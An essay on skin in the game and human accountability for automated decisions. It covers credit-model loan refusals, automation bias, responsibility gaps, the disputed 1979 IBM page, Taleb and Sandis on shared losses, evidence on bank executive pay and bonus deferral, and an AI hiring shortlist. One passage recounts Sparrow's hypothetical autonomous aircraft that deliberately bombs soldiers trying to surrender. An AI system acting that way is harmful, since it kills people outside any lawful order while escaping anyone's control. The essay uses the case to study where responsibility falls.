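# Skin in the Game and Human Accountability for Automated Decisions

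## Stake, accountability and authorship when a machine decides

People have skin in the game when they bear some of the harm that their decisions may cause to others. A surgeon shares the risk of an operation with the patient if a careless cut can end the surgeon's career. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, hold that anyone whose action might harm others has a duty to risk some damage as well. Organisations now use software to prepare or make decisions about credit, jobs, benefits and bail, and then put a person's name to the result. Often that person has nothing to lose if the result is wrong, and it is then unclear in what sense the decision was theirs.

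Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for an £8,000 loan to replace a van. A statistical model, which the bank's analysts fitted to the records of past borrowers, puts the plumber's chance of default above the bank's cut-off and marks the application for refusal. The refusal joins a queue of about two hundred on a clerk's screen. The clerk glances at it and approves the refusal, and the bank sends a letter with the clerk's name at the bottom.

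Suppose the model was wrong and the plumber would have repaid the loan in full. It is hard to say who made the decision. The clerk acted last but chose nothing. The analysts chose what the model should predict and a manager chose the cut-off, but none of them has ever heard of the plumber. The losses are easier to identify. The plumber loses the van and perhaps the work that went with it, while the clerk loses nothing. The bank loses some interest but will never know it, because someone who never gets a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it.

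An assessment of the stakes in automated lending can easily overlook the applicant who is wrongly refused. In an article for IBM, Bonderud (2025) reports an example from the consultant Guy Pearce, in which AI loan decisions count as fairly low stakes because, at worst, borrowers default and the lender has to take legal action. This counts only the lender's losses from approving loans.

The clerk example is realistic. According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, the American health insurer Cigna reportedly had a claim-review system that let company doctors deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds a claim.

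### From advice to full automation

Automated decision-making covers a range of arrangements. In the least automated, the model only advises. A loan officer reads the plumber's accounts, considers the score as one item among several, and makes up their own mind. In the next, the model recommends a decision and the officer accepts or overrides it. The model may instead filter applications, so that the officer sees only those that pass the cut-off. In a still more automated arrangement, a person can stop a decision but nobody expects them to, as with the clerk who can stop letters in the queue. Under full automation, the letter goes out without anyone looking at it, and people are involved only beforehand, in choosing the model, data and cut-off, and afterwards, in handling any complaints. An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to supervise, approve or override such a system at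 any of these points.

Filtering is the arrangement most likely to mislead, because the people who decide after the filter do use their own judgment. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes one hiring process with three levels of AI involvement. At the lowest level, no candidate is eliminated because of the AI. At the middle level, a selection meeting makes the choice but starts from an AI ranking, which anchors the discussion. At the highest level, the AI alone decides who never reaches an interview, and the interviewers judge the people who remain. Similarly, a bank officer who personally meets every applicant the model lets through may have authored every approval but none of the refusals.

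European law relies on human involvement in automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a clerk clicks to confirm each refusal, a bank can argue that its refusals fall outside those words. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters, identifies the same weakness: people who work with AI can call a final decision human-authored even when the AI has already structured the options. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the GDPR's human intervention and the EU AI Act's human oversight as versions of one safeguard, on which every regime relies. Whether that safeguard works depends on the condition of the person exercising it.

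### Exposure, answerability, accountability, authorship

A stake is anything a person has to gain or lose from a decision. Exposure is what they could lose, such as money, a job, a licence, liberty or reputation. Skin in the game is narrower than exposure. A person has it when the harm their decision does to others falls partly on them too. A clerk whose manager penalises slow work has plenty of exposure but no skin in the game, because the penalty makes the clerk faster without helping the people affected by the clerk's decisions.

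Answerability is the duty and the ability to give one's reasons to those entitled to ask for them. A person can have the duty without the ability. If the plumber calls to ask why the application was refused, the clerk may have no honest answer except that it came up marked for refusal.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens includes them because, without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only supplying information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI, with bank loans as one example. There, the forum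 puts its questions about the AI to a party responsible for it.

Authorship of a decision means using one's own judgment about its aims, standards and acceptance, not just signing it. For the loan, the aim is what the bank wants from its lending, the standard is what counts as a good enough risk, and acceptance is the judgment that this result is right for this applicant. The manager and the analysts set the aim and the standard, but quite possibly nobody made that final judgment about the applicant.

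Small changes to the bank example separate exposure, answerability, accountability and authorship. If the bank docks the clerk's bonus for every complaint about a letter, without asking for reasons, the clerk has only exposure. If it instead drops the penalty and requires the clerk to note in the file why each letter went out, and the applicant can read the note but nobody can act on it, the clerk has only answerability. The reason given ("score over the cut-off") explains why the letter was sent, not why the applicant was refused. If a review panel can question the clerk and reverse the refusal, but has no say over the clerk's pay or job, the clerk is accountable in Bovens's sense, which counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence. The clerk still has almost nothing to lose and no authorship. Accountability includes answerability, so it never occurs alone. A manager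 who thought hard about the cut-off, set it, and retired on a full pension before anyone asked about it has only authorship.

### What the loss depends on

A person has outcome exposure if they lose something when the result is bad, however carefully they decided. They have conduct exposure if they lose something when they decide carelessly, whatever the result. This distinction matches one in Bovens, who says an account may concern outcomes or procedures.

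Suppose the bank applies outcome exposure to lending by letting the clerk choose and taking an amount *L* from the clerk for every approved loan that ends in default. Approving an applicant whose chance of default is *p* costs the clerk *pL* on average, while refusing costs nothing, since nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have done. Refusal is therefore safer for the clerk whenever *p* is above zero, even if the applicant would almost certainly repay.

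Conduct exposure avoids this. Suppose opening a file takes the clerk effort worth *e*, and an auditor catches an unopened file with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*. The clerk has reason to open the file whenever *qF* is greater than *e*, whichever way the decision then goes. The weakness is that an auditor can check far more easily whether the clerk opened the file than whether the clerk thought about it.

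A personal interest in who wins differs from both outcome exposure and conduct exposure. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company stands to lose by the judgment, and so may not hear the case. That loss depends on which side wins, whether or not the judgment is right, whereas outcome exposure should depend on error and conduct exposure on carelessness. But a penalty for error can also create an interest in one result. A clerk who is penalised for defaults and never for wrongful refusals has, in effect, an interest in refusing. The bank may have meant to penalise mistakes in general, but its penalty can apply to only one kind.

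### Automation bias and the responsibility gap

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. It arises partly because automation leaves people the monitoring role they are worst at, as Bainbridge observed in 1983 (cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. Some evidence suggests that having nothing at stake also makes the bias worse. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had neither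 stake nor expertise, such as predicting reoffending. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task like their own, which the survey explains by saying that many earlier participants had no incentive to check. That may be right, but the experts also knew more, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having a stake from that of expertise.

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues that responsibility requires control, because it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not know about or choose. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for what the machine does if it runs as specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. A machine that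 learns does not fit this division, because its behaviour comes partly from experience that neither maker nor operator chose or could predict. One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer and is meant for places with no senior pathologist. Its designers have tuned it to avoid missing cancers, accepting false alarms as a result. When it diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, the programmer has done the best that anyone could, and there is no expert on site who might have caught the error.

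Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes the point with an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly offered to surrender. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and in any case could not predict the choices of a system that learns. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not control its choice of target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. An army could decree that the officer is responsible, but Sparrow objects that this risks punishing a person for something they could not control. Such a person is a moral crumple zone, someone placed so that they take the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. Sparrow sees a version of the problem even where a human makes the final decision, as when a pilot fires based on a display in which software has already sorted friend from foe. The bank's clerk is in much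 the same position, and would be a crumple zone if the bank responded to a scandal over its refusals by dismissing the clerk.

Not everyone accepts that there is a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of driving but does it anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash, yet most people would hold them responsible because they knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the foreseeable kinds of harm it causes, and a gap opens only where nobody could or should have foreseen the harm. This seems right about the loan. Any lender knows that a credit model will turn away some people who would have repaid. The manager knowingly took that risk, so the argument shifts responsibility to the manager from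 the person named on the letter. That leaves the older problem of many hands, in which several people share responsibility and it is hard to say how much belongs to each.

### The IBM page

The best-known statement of the worry appears in a photograph of a typed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. The page reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

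The slogan's origin is poorly documented. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by someone who gave the date and described the source as internal training. The same person later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where a reference librarian searched several times and found nothing. This is weak evidence against the page's authenticity, since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Accounts of who found the page also differ. Wareing describes someone going through their father's work papers, while a discussion on the forum Metabunk describes a poster who worked at IBM. Bonderud's article on IBM's own site credits an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without further reference, and Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*,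 calls the slogan hard to track down definitively.

Metabunk's contributors have copied out text that shows through the page from other sheets. It includes a "computer mandate", with accountability given as "none whatsoever", and a list of "travesties", among them "computer as manager" and "computer as god". This looks like the rest of a real handout, so the page is probably genuine. But only one person's word supports the date, and no one can show that the page came from a manual.

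The reasoning on the page depends on an unstated premise, that whoever makes a management decision must be someone others can hold to account. One Metabunk contributor replies that the person who delegated the decision is accountable anyway. Masley goes further in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, arguing that social punishment is a clumsy way to improve behaviour and that engineers have a better one for computers, because they can watch everything a computer does and rewrite it when it goes wrong. That is a good reply if better behaviour is all that accountability is for. Even then, somebody has to discover the error and have a reason to correct it, and the bank will not discover the error in the plumber's case.

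### Three claims about exposure

People who say the clerk should have skin in the game may mean any of three things, and Masley's reply addresses only one of them.

People who want decision-makers to have skin in the game may mean that exposure makes them decide better. Evidence can settle whether clerks with something to lose catch more of the model's mistakes. The clerks might also grow timid, or learn to leave a tidy record. If another method, such as better software or a second reader, caught more errors at less cost, this argument would give no further reason to put anyone at risk.

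They may mean that exposure makes accountability fair. The plumber had no say in the decision but bears a loss from it, and it seems wrong that those who made it and profit from it should bear none. Exposure could be fair in this sense even if it improved nobody's decisions. Fairness also limits who should be exposed, because penalizing someone who lacks the time, information or authority to change the result would add another unfairness.

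Or they may mean that exposure is part of authorship, so that a person with nothing to lose has not fully made the decision, however good their reasons. Error counts could not establish this. If two loan officers read the plumber's file with equal care and refuse the loan for the same reasons, one may stand to lose her job if the refusal proves unjust, while the other retires tomorrow. Both exercise the same judgment over aims, standards and acceptance, so anyone who thinks that only one of them is the author of her decision has to explain what the risk adds.

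## Bankers and the argument for sharing losses

Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and Sandis, a philosopher, argue that exposure to losses improves decisions and that fairness demands it. Most of their examples come from finance, where researchers can best test the idea because banks and courts keep records of what bankers owned and lost.

### Losses that seldom show

The argument starts from the problem that, when a few rare events cause most of the harm in an activity, an observer learns little about the risk from a long run of good results. Banks are the standard example. According to Taleb and Sandis, they earn steadily for years and then lose all the accumulated profit in a short episode, as in 1982–83, 1991 and 2008.

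The person taking a risk knows which disasters he would not pay for, even if he knows no more than an observer about how likely they are. If his pay rises with gains and never falls below zero, he does best by choosing work that brings frequent small gains and a rare large loss, because he is paid for the gains and someone else bears the loss. Corporate managers are paid this way, since they receive a bonus in a good year and owe nothing in a bad one. By the paper's figures, American stock investors ended up as much as two trillion dollars worse off between 2000 and 2010 than if they had held cash, while managers collected more than four hundred billion in pay.

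The remedy they admire comes from Hammurabi's code, which is about 3,800 years old. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was to be put to death. They call this "the best risk-management rule ever", and their reason is again about information. A builder who wants to save money will skimp on the foundations, where nobody looks. He already knows about faults that an inspector would have to find, and liability gives him a reason to avoid them.

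They don't want the rule applied literally. The Talmud's commentators on "an eye for an eye" asked what should happen when a blind man puts out someone's eye, and concluded that it had to mean compensation. A loss of money can serve as the penalty if it is large enough to deter, and so can a loss of reputation if people can see who made the mistake, as they often can with a surgeon. Reputation doesn't work when the harm comes late and nobody can trace it to a person. Officials in a small town feel shame when they hurt their neighbours, but "spreadsheets do not make people feel shame", and in a large central administration the errors are out of sight.

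Economists mostly treat penalties as deterrents. Taleb and Sandis add that exposure to losses also filters out people who handle risk badly. A bad driver eventually crashes and stops driving, and an unskilled forecaster who bets his own money eventually loses it all. Deterrence works on people who knowingly hide risks, but the filter also works on people who sincerely misjudge them, because it does not require anyone to respond to an incentive. However, the filter is slow and acts only after the harm, which may fall on others, as when a bad driver's crash kills someone else.

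They describe their rule as certainly necessary and perhaps not sufficient. They argue that no other method of managing risk can replace exposure when the person who gains from a risk doesn't bear the losses and nobody else can see how large the risk is. That leaves room for other methods when outsiders can see the risk. If Masley is right that engineers can watch everything a computer does, the case for exposure is weaker for the part of a decision that the computer makes. His point would weaken the case less for the part that a manager makes, such as choosing how thoroughly to test the software before using it. For cases where nobody can enforce exposure, the paper suggests redesigning the system so that errors do less damage.

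### Symmetry and luck

The moral half of the argument does not depend on any one ethical theory. Taleb and Sandis cite "an eye for an eye", the golden rule, its negative version (do not do to others what you would not want done to you) and Kant's test of whether one could will one's own principle as a universal law. They admit that each is faulty as worded. Under the golden rule, for example, a man who would like a stranger to kiss him ought to kiss the stranger. But all four principles require symmetry, which Taleb and Sandis treat as a constraint on every ethical theory. They argue that we should distrust anyone who appeals to any theory to justify keeping the gains from a risk while other people bear the losses.

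Symmetry explains why the plumber has a complaint against the bank, but not why the person who made the decision must be the one to pay. When a fully insured driver causes a crash, the insurer compensates the victim. That would be enough if fairness to the victim were all that mattered. The argument that the driver should also lose something depends on the claim about deterrence, or on a further claim that people who impose risks deserve to share them.

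Philosophers call it "moral luck" when chance seems to affect how much blame a person deserves. In the usual example, two drivers are equally reckless but only one kills a pedestrian. Taleb and Sandis attribute to Bernard Williams the view that the unlucky driver is guilty of something worse, and to Kant's followers the view that both are guilty only of recklessness. They reject both views, arguing that anyone who drives recklessly takes on the risk of manslaughter, and that this is morally as bad when nobody dies as when somebody does. Bad luck does not excuse a harm one could reasonably have foreseen, including harm from a whole course of action. If one in a thousand actions of some type ends in tragedy, a person who performs thousands of them cannot use the low risk of each one as an excuse. The same applies to a lender whose model repeats one choice many thousands of times.

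The account of luck is hard to reconcile with Hammurabi's rule for builders. If the two drivers are equally bad, the penalty should depend only on conduct, but Hammurabi's depends on the result. Of two builders who skimp equally, only the one whose house falls down dies, and a careful builder whose house falls in an earthquake might die too. The best defence of the rule is that nobody can see the foundations, so only a penalty for collapse has any chance of reaching a builder who skimped. By the same reasoning, conduct exposure is fairer where an auditor can examine how someone made a decision.

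### Pay without losses

A simpler version of the paper's mathematics gives the same result. In this version, an agent makes the same bet in every period with other people's money. The bet gains with probability *F*, and the average gain is *E*. The agent keeps a share *g* of each gain, pays nothing toward a loss, and loses the job after the first loss.

Let *N* be the number of gains the agent can expect before that first loss. With chance *F* the first bet gains, which counts as one, and the agent then faces exactly the same prospect again. Otherwise the job is over. So *N* = *F*(1 + *N*), which gives *N* = *F*/(1 − *F*). The agent's expected pay over the whole job is therefore

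*g* × *E* × *F*/(1 − *F*).

Taleb and Sandis reach this result by adding up the chances of every possible run of gains, and treat it as an approximation for a long career. It doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so an agent can raise his pay by making losses rarer, even if each one becomes so large that the bet loses money on average.

Two invented bets show how extreme this can be. Bet A has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Bet B has a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 0.5. The agent's share is 10%.

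| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of one bet | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Expected gains before the first loss | 9 | 1.5 |
| Agent's expected pay, sharing gains only | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Agent's expected pay, sharing gains and losses | −1.1 | +0.1 |

The investor should want B, which makes money, and avoid A, which loses it. An agent who shares only the gains earns six times as much from A. If the agent also has to pay 10% of the loss that ends the job, A brings 0.1 × (9 − 20), or −1.1, and B brings 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.5), or +0.1, so the agent now wants what the investor wants. (The figure −1.1 appears twice by coincidence. The first is the average of a single bet, and the second is the agent's tenth of what a whole run of bets loses.)

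The agent's share of the losses can be smaller than the agent's share of the gains. With these numbers, a little under 4% of losses is enough to make B the better choice for the agent. But the agent has to be able to pay. Ten per cent of the loss in A is 2, and an agent who could pay at most 0.8 would do at least as well with A as with B. The less a person owns relative to the harm, the weaker the deterrent, and some harms are too large for anyone to pay for.

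The agent in this example already faces the filter, because he loses his job after the first loss, but he still prefers bet A if he doesn't share the losses. Dismissing him is meant to protect his next employer, and it doesn't recover the 20 that his current employer has lost. Even the next employer may not be protected, because track records favour the wrong people. An agent who keeps taking bet A has a 35% chance of ten gains in a row, compared with about 0.6% for bet B, so anyone who promotes on results will promote the agent who takes bet A.

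Promotion then makes the loss bigger. Taleb and Sandis consider employers who trust a successful agent with more money each period. Their table gives the factor that multiplies the agent's share of an average gain. For an agent with a 0.9 chance of a gain, the factor is 5.47 if the stake stays constant and 19.59 if it grows by about 10% a period. (The 5.47 is less than the 9 above, apparently because the table stops at twenty periods.) For an agent with a 0.6 chance, the same growth raises the factor only from 1.5 to 2.57. Their real example is IndyMac, an American mortgage lender whose risks kept growing while it had no losses, until it failed in the subprime crisis.

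A manager who installs a decision-making model can be in the same position as the agent. Suppose the manager at the plumber's bank replaces a team of loan officers with the credit model, saves £100,000 a quarter in wages, and receives a tenth of that as a bonus. The analysts fitted the model to records from good years. Each quarter there is a one in ten chance of a recession, in which many of the borrowers the model approved would default together and cost the bank £2 million. This is bet A in units of £100,000. The manager can expect £90,000 in bonuses before the recession comes, along with a reputation for steady savings, while the bank can expect to lose £1.1 million. If the manager owed a tenth of the eventual loss, £200,000, he would have good reason to test the model against a recession first, or to keep the loan officers.

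That arrangement would not help the plumber, because wrongful refusals never appear among the bank's losses. Before anyone could be charged for them, the bank would have to estimate how common they are, for instance by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the model marks for refusal and counting how many repay.

### Bankers who married before and after a law

The argument is hard to test on real bankers because they usually choose their exposure. A banker who accepts pay that depends heavily on results probably differs in other ways from one who wants a safe salary. A good test needs a source of exposure that has little to do with the banker's appetite for risk.

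Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used New England's marriage laws to compare bankers. Under the older rules, a husband generally controlled his wife's property, and his creditors could take much of it. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers could therefore run similar banks with different amounts of household wealth at risk, depending on when they married. The study covers 1867 to 1880, which includes the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, when bad lending came to light.

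Banks whose managers had less to lose, because they had married after a law that reduced their liability, borrowed more relative to their capital. They made more risky and fraudulent loans and took longer to admit losses. In the depression they lost more capital and deposits. These effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that firms invested more, although encouraging investment is the usual defence of limited liability.

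This is the best evidence for the first half of Taleb and Sandis's argument. The slow recognition of losses is what one would expect from people who gain by hiding them. Inexperience could also explain the bad loans, since bankers who married later were probably younger, but it would not easily explain why the effects grew with the amount of liability that the law removed.

### Chief executives before the 2008 crisis

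After the 2008 financial crisis, many economists and politicians blamed the way banks paid their executives. If they were right, banks whose chief executives owned a lot of the bank's shares should have done better than other banks, because those executives would share the losses.

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this on 95 American banks, including the large investment banks. For each chief executive, they calculated how many dollars he would gain or lose if the share price moved by 1%, based on his holdings of shares and options at the end of 2006. They compared that amount with how the bank's shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for the bank's size, its share performance in 2006 and the ratio of its book value to its market value.

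The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and the median holding was about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers more than $900 million. Both banks collapsed in 2008. The World Bank's *CEO pay at banks is not to blame for the credit crisis* argues that, with so much skin in the game, it would have made little sense for these executives to knowingly reduce their shareholders' wealth.

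Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in the dollar measure was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 percentage points lower. The result held without the investment banks, so Lehman and Bear Stearns alone do not explain it. Large cash bonuses and option holdings, which critics had blamed, had no clear relation to performance once Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for other differences between banks.

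The study gives good reason to doubt that large shareholdings protected banks, but weaker reason to think they did damage. A bank's share returns were significantly related to the dollar value of its chief executive's stake, but not to the percentage of the bank he owned. A bank that had prospered for years on risky mortgages would have had a high share price by 2006, which would have made its chief executive's stake large in dollars whether or not the stake affected his judgment. The study's controls only partly account for this.

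Fahlenbrach and Stulz estimate that the average chief executive lost $31.5 million on his shares by the end of 2008, about half their value, although the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales, and a search of the filings found no hedges against a fall in the share price. Executives who saw the crisis coming could have avoided most of these losses.

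One reply is that the executives had already taken out a lot of money through cash bonuses and share sales, which Fahlenbrach and Stulz agree were large. A person who has banked a fortune can lose another and still come out ahead, which is the asymmetry that Taleb and Sandis complain of. Other research points the same way. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Kolasinski and Yang, who found that American financial firms had more exposure to subprime mortgages, and were more likely to get into financial distress, when their chief executives could cash out their shares and options sooner. The same review includes a study by Erel and colleagues that found no relation between chief executives' incentives and their banks' holdings of highly rated mortgage securities. The evidence on pay before the crisis is therefore mixed, but the evidence in favour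 of exposure concerns how long executives had to keep their stakes, and the size of the stakes seems to matter less.

### Why the two cases differ

Bankers with more to lose ran safer banks in New England, but not in 2008. Part of the explanation is probably overconfidence. A penalty deters a person only to the extent that he expects to incur it. If the agent in bet A must pay 10% of the loss, he should refuse the bet, because the true chance of a loss is one in ten. But if he believes the chance is one in a hundred, he expects 99 gains before the loss, and so expects his pay to be 0.1 × (99 − 20), or +7.9. He will prefer A to B as long as he believes the chance is below about one in 22. He would also willingly put his own money into A, which an outsider would take as a reassuring sign.

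The chief executives who kept their shares through 2007 and 2008 behaved like this agent. Taleb and Sandis anticipate the problem in a footnote, citing research by Malmendier and Tate on overconfident chief executives who invest too heavily in their own companies and then take more risk because they have skin in the game. They answer that the rule may not be sufficient, and that people who understand risk poorly are more likely to ruin themselves under it. The rule again acts as a filter, but in banking it removes bad risk-takers only after the damage is done. Of the 95 banks in the study of 2008, six had been delisted and twelve had been taken over by the end of that year.

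The same weakness matters for automated decisions. A manager who believes a supplier's figures for a model's accuracy will accept a penalty for the model's errors without testing it any harder, because he does not expect it to make any. Exposure to losses gives people a reason to investigate only if they suspect there is something they do not know.

The other part of the explanation is that shareholders may want a bank to take risks that are bad for everyone else. The banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied had, on average, tangible equity worth only 6.7% of their tangible assets. Depositors and other lenders had supplied the rest. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 7 might take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 8 or losing 10, which loses 1 on average. The shareholders gain 8 if it succeeds but lose only their 7 if it fails, and the lenders, or the taxpayers who insure the deposits,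 lose the other 3. On average the shareholders gain 0.5 and everyone else loses 1.5.

A chief executive whose fortune is in the bank's shares has the same interest in that gamble as the other shareholders. He can lose a lot, but his losses stop when the shares are worth nothing, and the harm continues past that point. Paying executives in shares solves the problem of managers neglecting shareholders, but it can worsen the problem of shareholders profiting at the public's expense. The New England banker who had married under the old law could lose more than his shares, because his creditors could also pursue property the household owned outside the bank.

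The two explanations are compatible. A chief executive could have known that a line of business was risky, thought the risk worthwhile for shareholders, and badly underestimated it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz favour a similar view, that the executives took risks they thought would profit their shareholders and were surprised by the results. If the executives had knowingly exploited depositors, more of them would have sold their shares.

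### Bonuses that banks can take back

Regulators responded to the crisis partly by trying to give bankers something to lose. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) describes the main devices. Under deferral, the bank pays part of a bonus years after awarding it. Under malus, the bank cancels some or all of the deferred part if serious losses or misconduct come to light before it is paid. Under clawback, the bank demands back a bonus it has already paid. Either losses or misconduct can trigger malus and clawback, so both combine outcome exposure with conduct exposure.

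Laboratory experiments support the basic idea. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, found that people took more risk when a bonus rose with investment gains but did not fall with losses, and that malus reduced this effect. In a later experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus and a cap on bonuses both reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended on a person's own results, but were much less effective when it depended on beating others. Participants took less risk when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. Many bankers must keep up with reckless colleagues, which gives them a reason to take similar risks even if they may later lose the bonus.

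Evidence from actual banks is less clear. In 2010, Britain introduced a pay code that, among other things, made banks defer part of their bonuses. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared British banks with other British companies before and after the code. Systemic risk, the danger that one firm's trouble will spread through the financial system, rose in both groups, but less at the banks. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out. But De Angelis and colleagues point out that the improvement disappears when British banks are compared with banks in the European Union or the United States. Banks everywhere faced stricter rules after the crisis, so the pay code may not have caused the improvement.

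Banks can also soften such rules by adjusting pay. In 2016 British regulators lengthened the minimum deferral period for bonuses from three years to five or seven for some senior bankers, and left it unchanged for others. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared the two groups at six large banks. Total pay rose more for the bankers with the longer wait, which suggests that the banks compensated them for it. Promotions and other rules that began in the same year may explain some of the rise. Some banks had been deferring more than the minimum, and this extra deferral nearly halved for the bankers with the longer wait. The reduction was small because the extra deferral had averaged only about 5% of bonuses.

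The higher pay makes the incentive more expensive for the bank but does not remove it. A banker who receives a larger salary in exchange for a longer wait still loses the deferred bonus if things go wrong. Shifting pay from bonuses to salaries does more damage, because it leaves the bank less to cancel. This happened after the European Union tried to discourage risk in 2014 by capping bonuses at the amount of fixed pay, or twice that amount with shareholders' approval. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that among bankers whose bonuses were close to the higher limit, fixed pay grew about 5% more the following year than it did for similar colleagues.

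Britain removed the cap in 2023, so De Angelis and colleagues could study the effect of lifting it by comparing British banks with banks in the European Union, where the cap remained. Variable pay for top managers rose by about 32% relative to the European banks, and fixed pay fell by about 15%. They found little evidence of an immediate rise in the risk of extreme losses, judged partly by what investors paid to insure against a bank's default. But British banks borrowed more relative to their equity, and their shares became more sensitive to movements in the whole market. The price of default insurance may have begun to rise in early 2025, though the evidence for that is weak. By the reasoning of Taleb and Sandis, two years without extreme losses would be little evidence of safety, since such pay would encourage risks that rarely produce losses.

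Deferring a banker's pay too briefly releases the money before the losses appear, but longer deferral is not always better. In a theoretical model, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find that moderate deferral reliably makes a manager more careful about risk only if the manager has good enough prospects elsewhere. Otherwise the effect depends on how quickly information about the results arrives. Very long mandatory deferral makes managers in the model less careful.

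British regulators have recently cut the longest wait for a full bonus from eight years to four, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). They have also reduced the amount at risk. A senior banker with a £1 million bonus previously had to defer £600,000. The new rules require deferral of 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, which comes to £468,000. The regulators hope that banks will respond by moving pay from salaries back into bonuses, which would put more of it at risk.

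The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) supports the choice of four years with the regulator's own analysis of recent cases, in which 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision and fewer than half within three. The other 30% surfaced after the new minimum period ends, when the bank would have to rely on clawback or on cancelling other unpaid bonuses. The analysis can also only count outcomes that somebody discovered. If nobody traces a loss to the decision that caused it, the banker keeps the bonus, however long the bank withholds it first.

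## Whether a recruiter who approves an AI shortlist has authored the decision

The evidence from banking concerns whether exposure makes people decide better. It leaves open whether a person with nothing to lose can be the real author of a decision. Philosophers have approached that question mainly through invented cases, and Walton (2026) gives one about hiring in *The Decision No One Authored*. A firm adopts an AI system trained on its past hiring records to predict which applicants will become what the firm calls "high performers". The system ranks applicants and returns a shortlist, which a recruiter reviews before deciding whom to advance. She can always override the system, and the firm can identify who signed off. Walton argues that she controls the decision but has not authored it, because she never examined what "high performer" meant.

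Walton is an independent researcher who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and Walton used AI models to help draft it. Its argument relies on reasoning alone, with no observations of real recruiters.

A label like "high performer" can hide an important choice. Suppose it means someone who gets a top rating from their manager in their first year. Amy has a 30% chance of a top rating and a 40% chance of staying three years. Ben's chances are 25% and 80%. The system ranks Amy first. If the firm had set it up to predict who would stay, it would have ranked Ben first, and both rankings could be equally accurate. The recruiter sees only the order of the names. Whoever chose managers' ratings as the measure in effect chose Amy over Ben, perhaps years before either applied, and may have considered it a technical detail.

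### Five points at which someone has to judge

Walton defines authorship as answerable judgment at five points. Two of them concern the aims and standards behind a ranking, which Walton calls the evaluative frame. Someone can settle those two once for many decisions, but the other three come up with every decision.

First, the recruiter did not choose the system's goal. Whether a hiring tool should predict length of service, output or something richer depends on what the firm values in its staff. In Walton's example, nobody else at the firm made that choice either, because the firm bought a tool with a definition of merit already built in.

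Someone also has to set the standard that a shortlist must meet before anyone acts on it. Walton insists that this standard come from outside the model, because otherwise the system both produces the work and certifies it. The recruiter had no such standard and treated the ranking itself as evidence of who was best. She could have required, for example, that the shortlist include most of the applicants whom two experienced colleagues had picked independently. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if nobody can hold a machine responsible, that affects when its output can count as a reason to believe something. When a colleague recommends an applicant, the recruiter can ask why, and can complain later if the recommendation was careless. Nobody answers for the ranking in that way unless someone has tested the system and vouches for its results.

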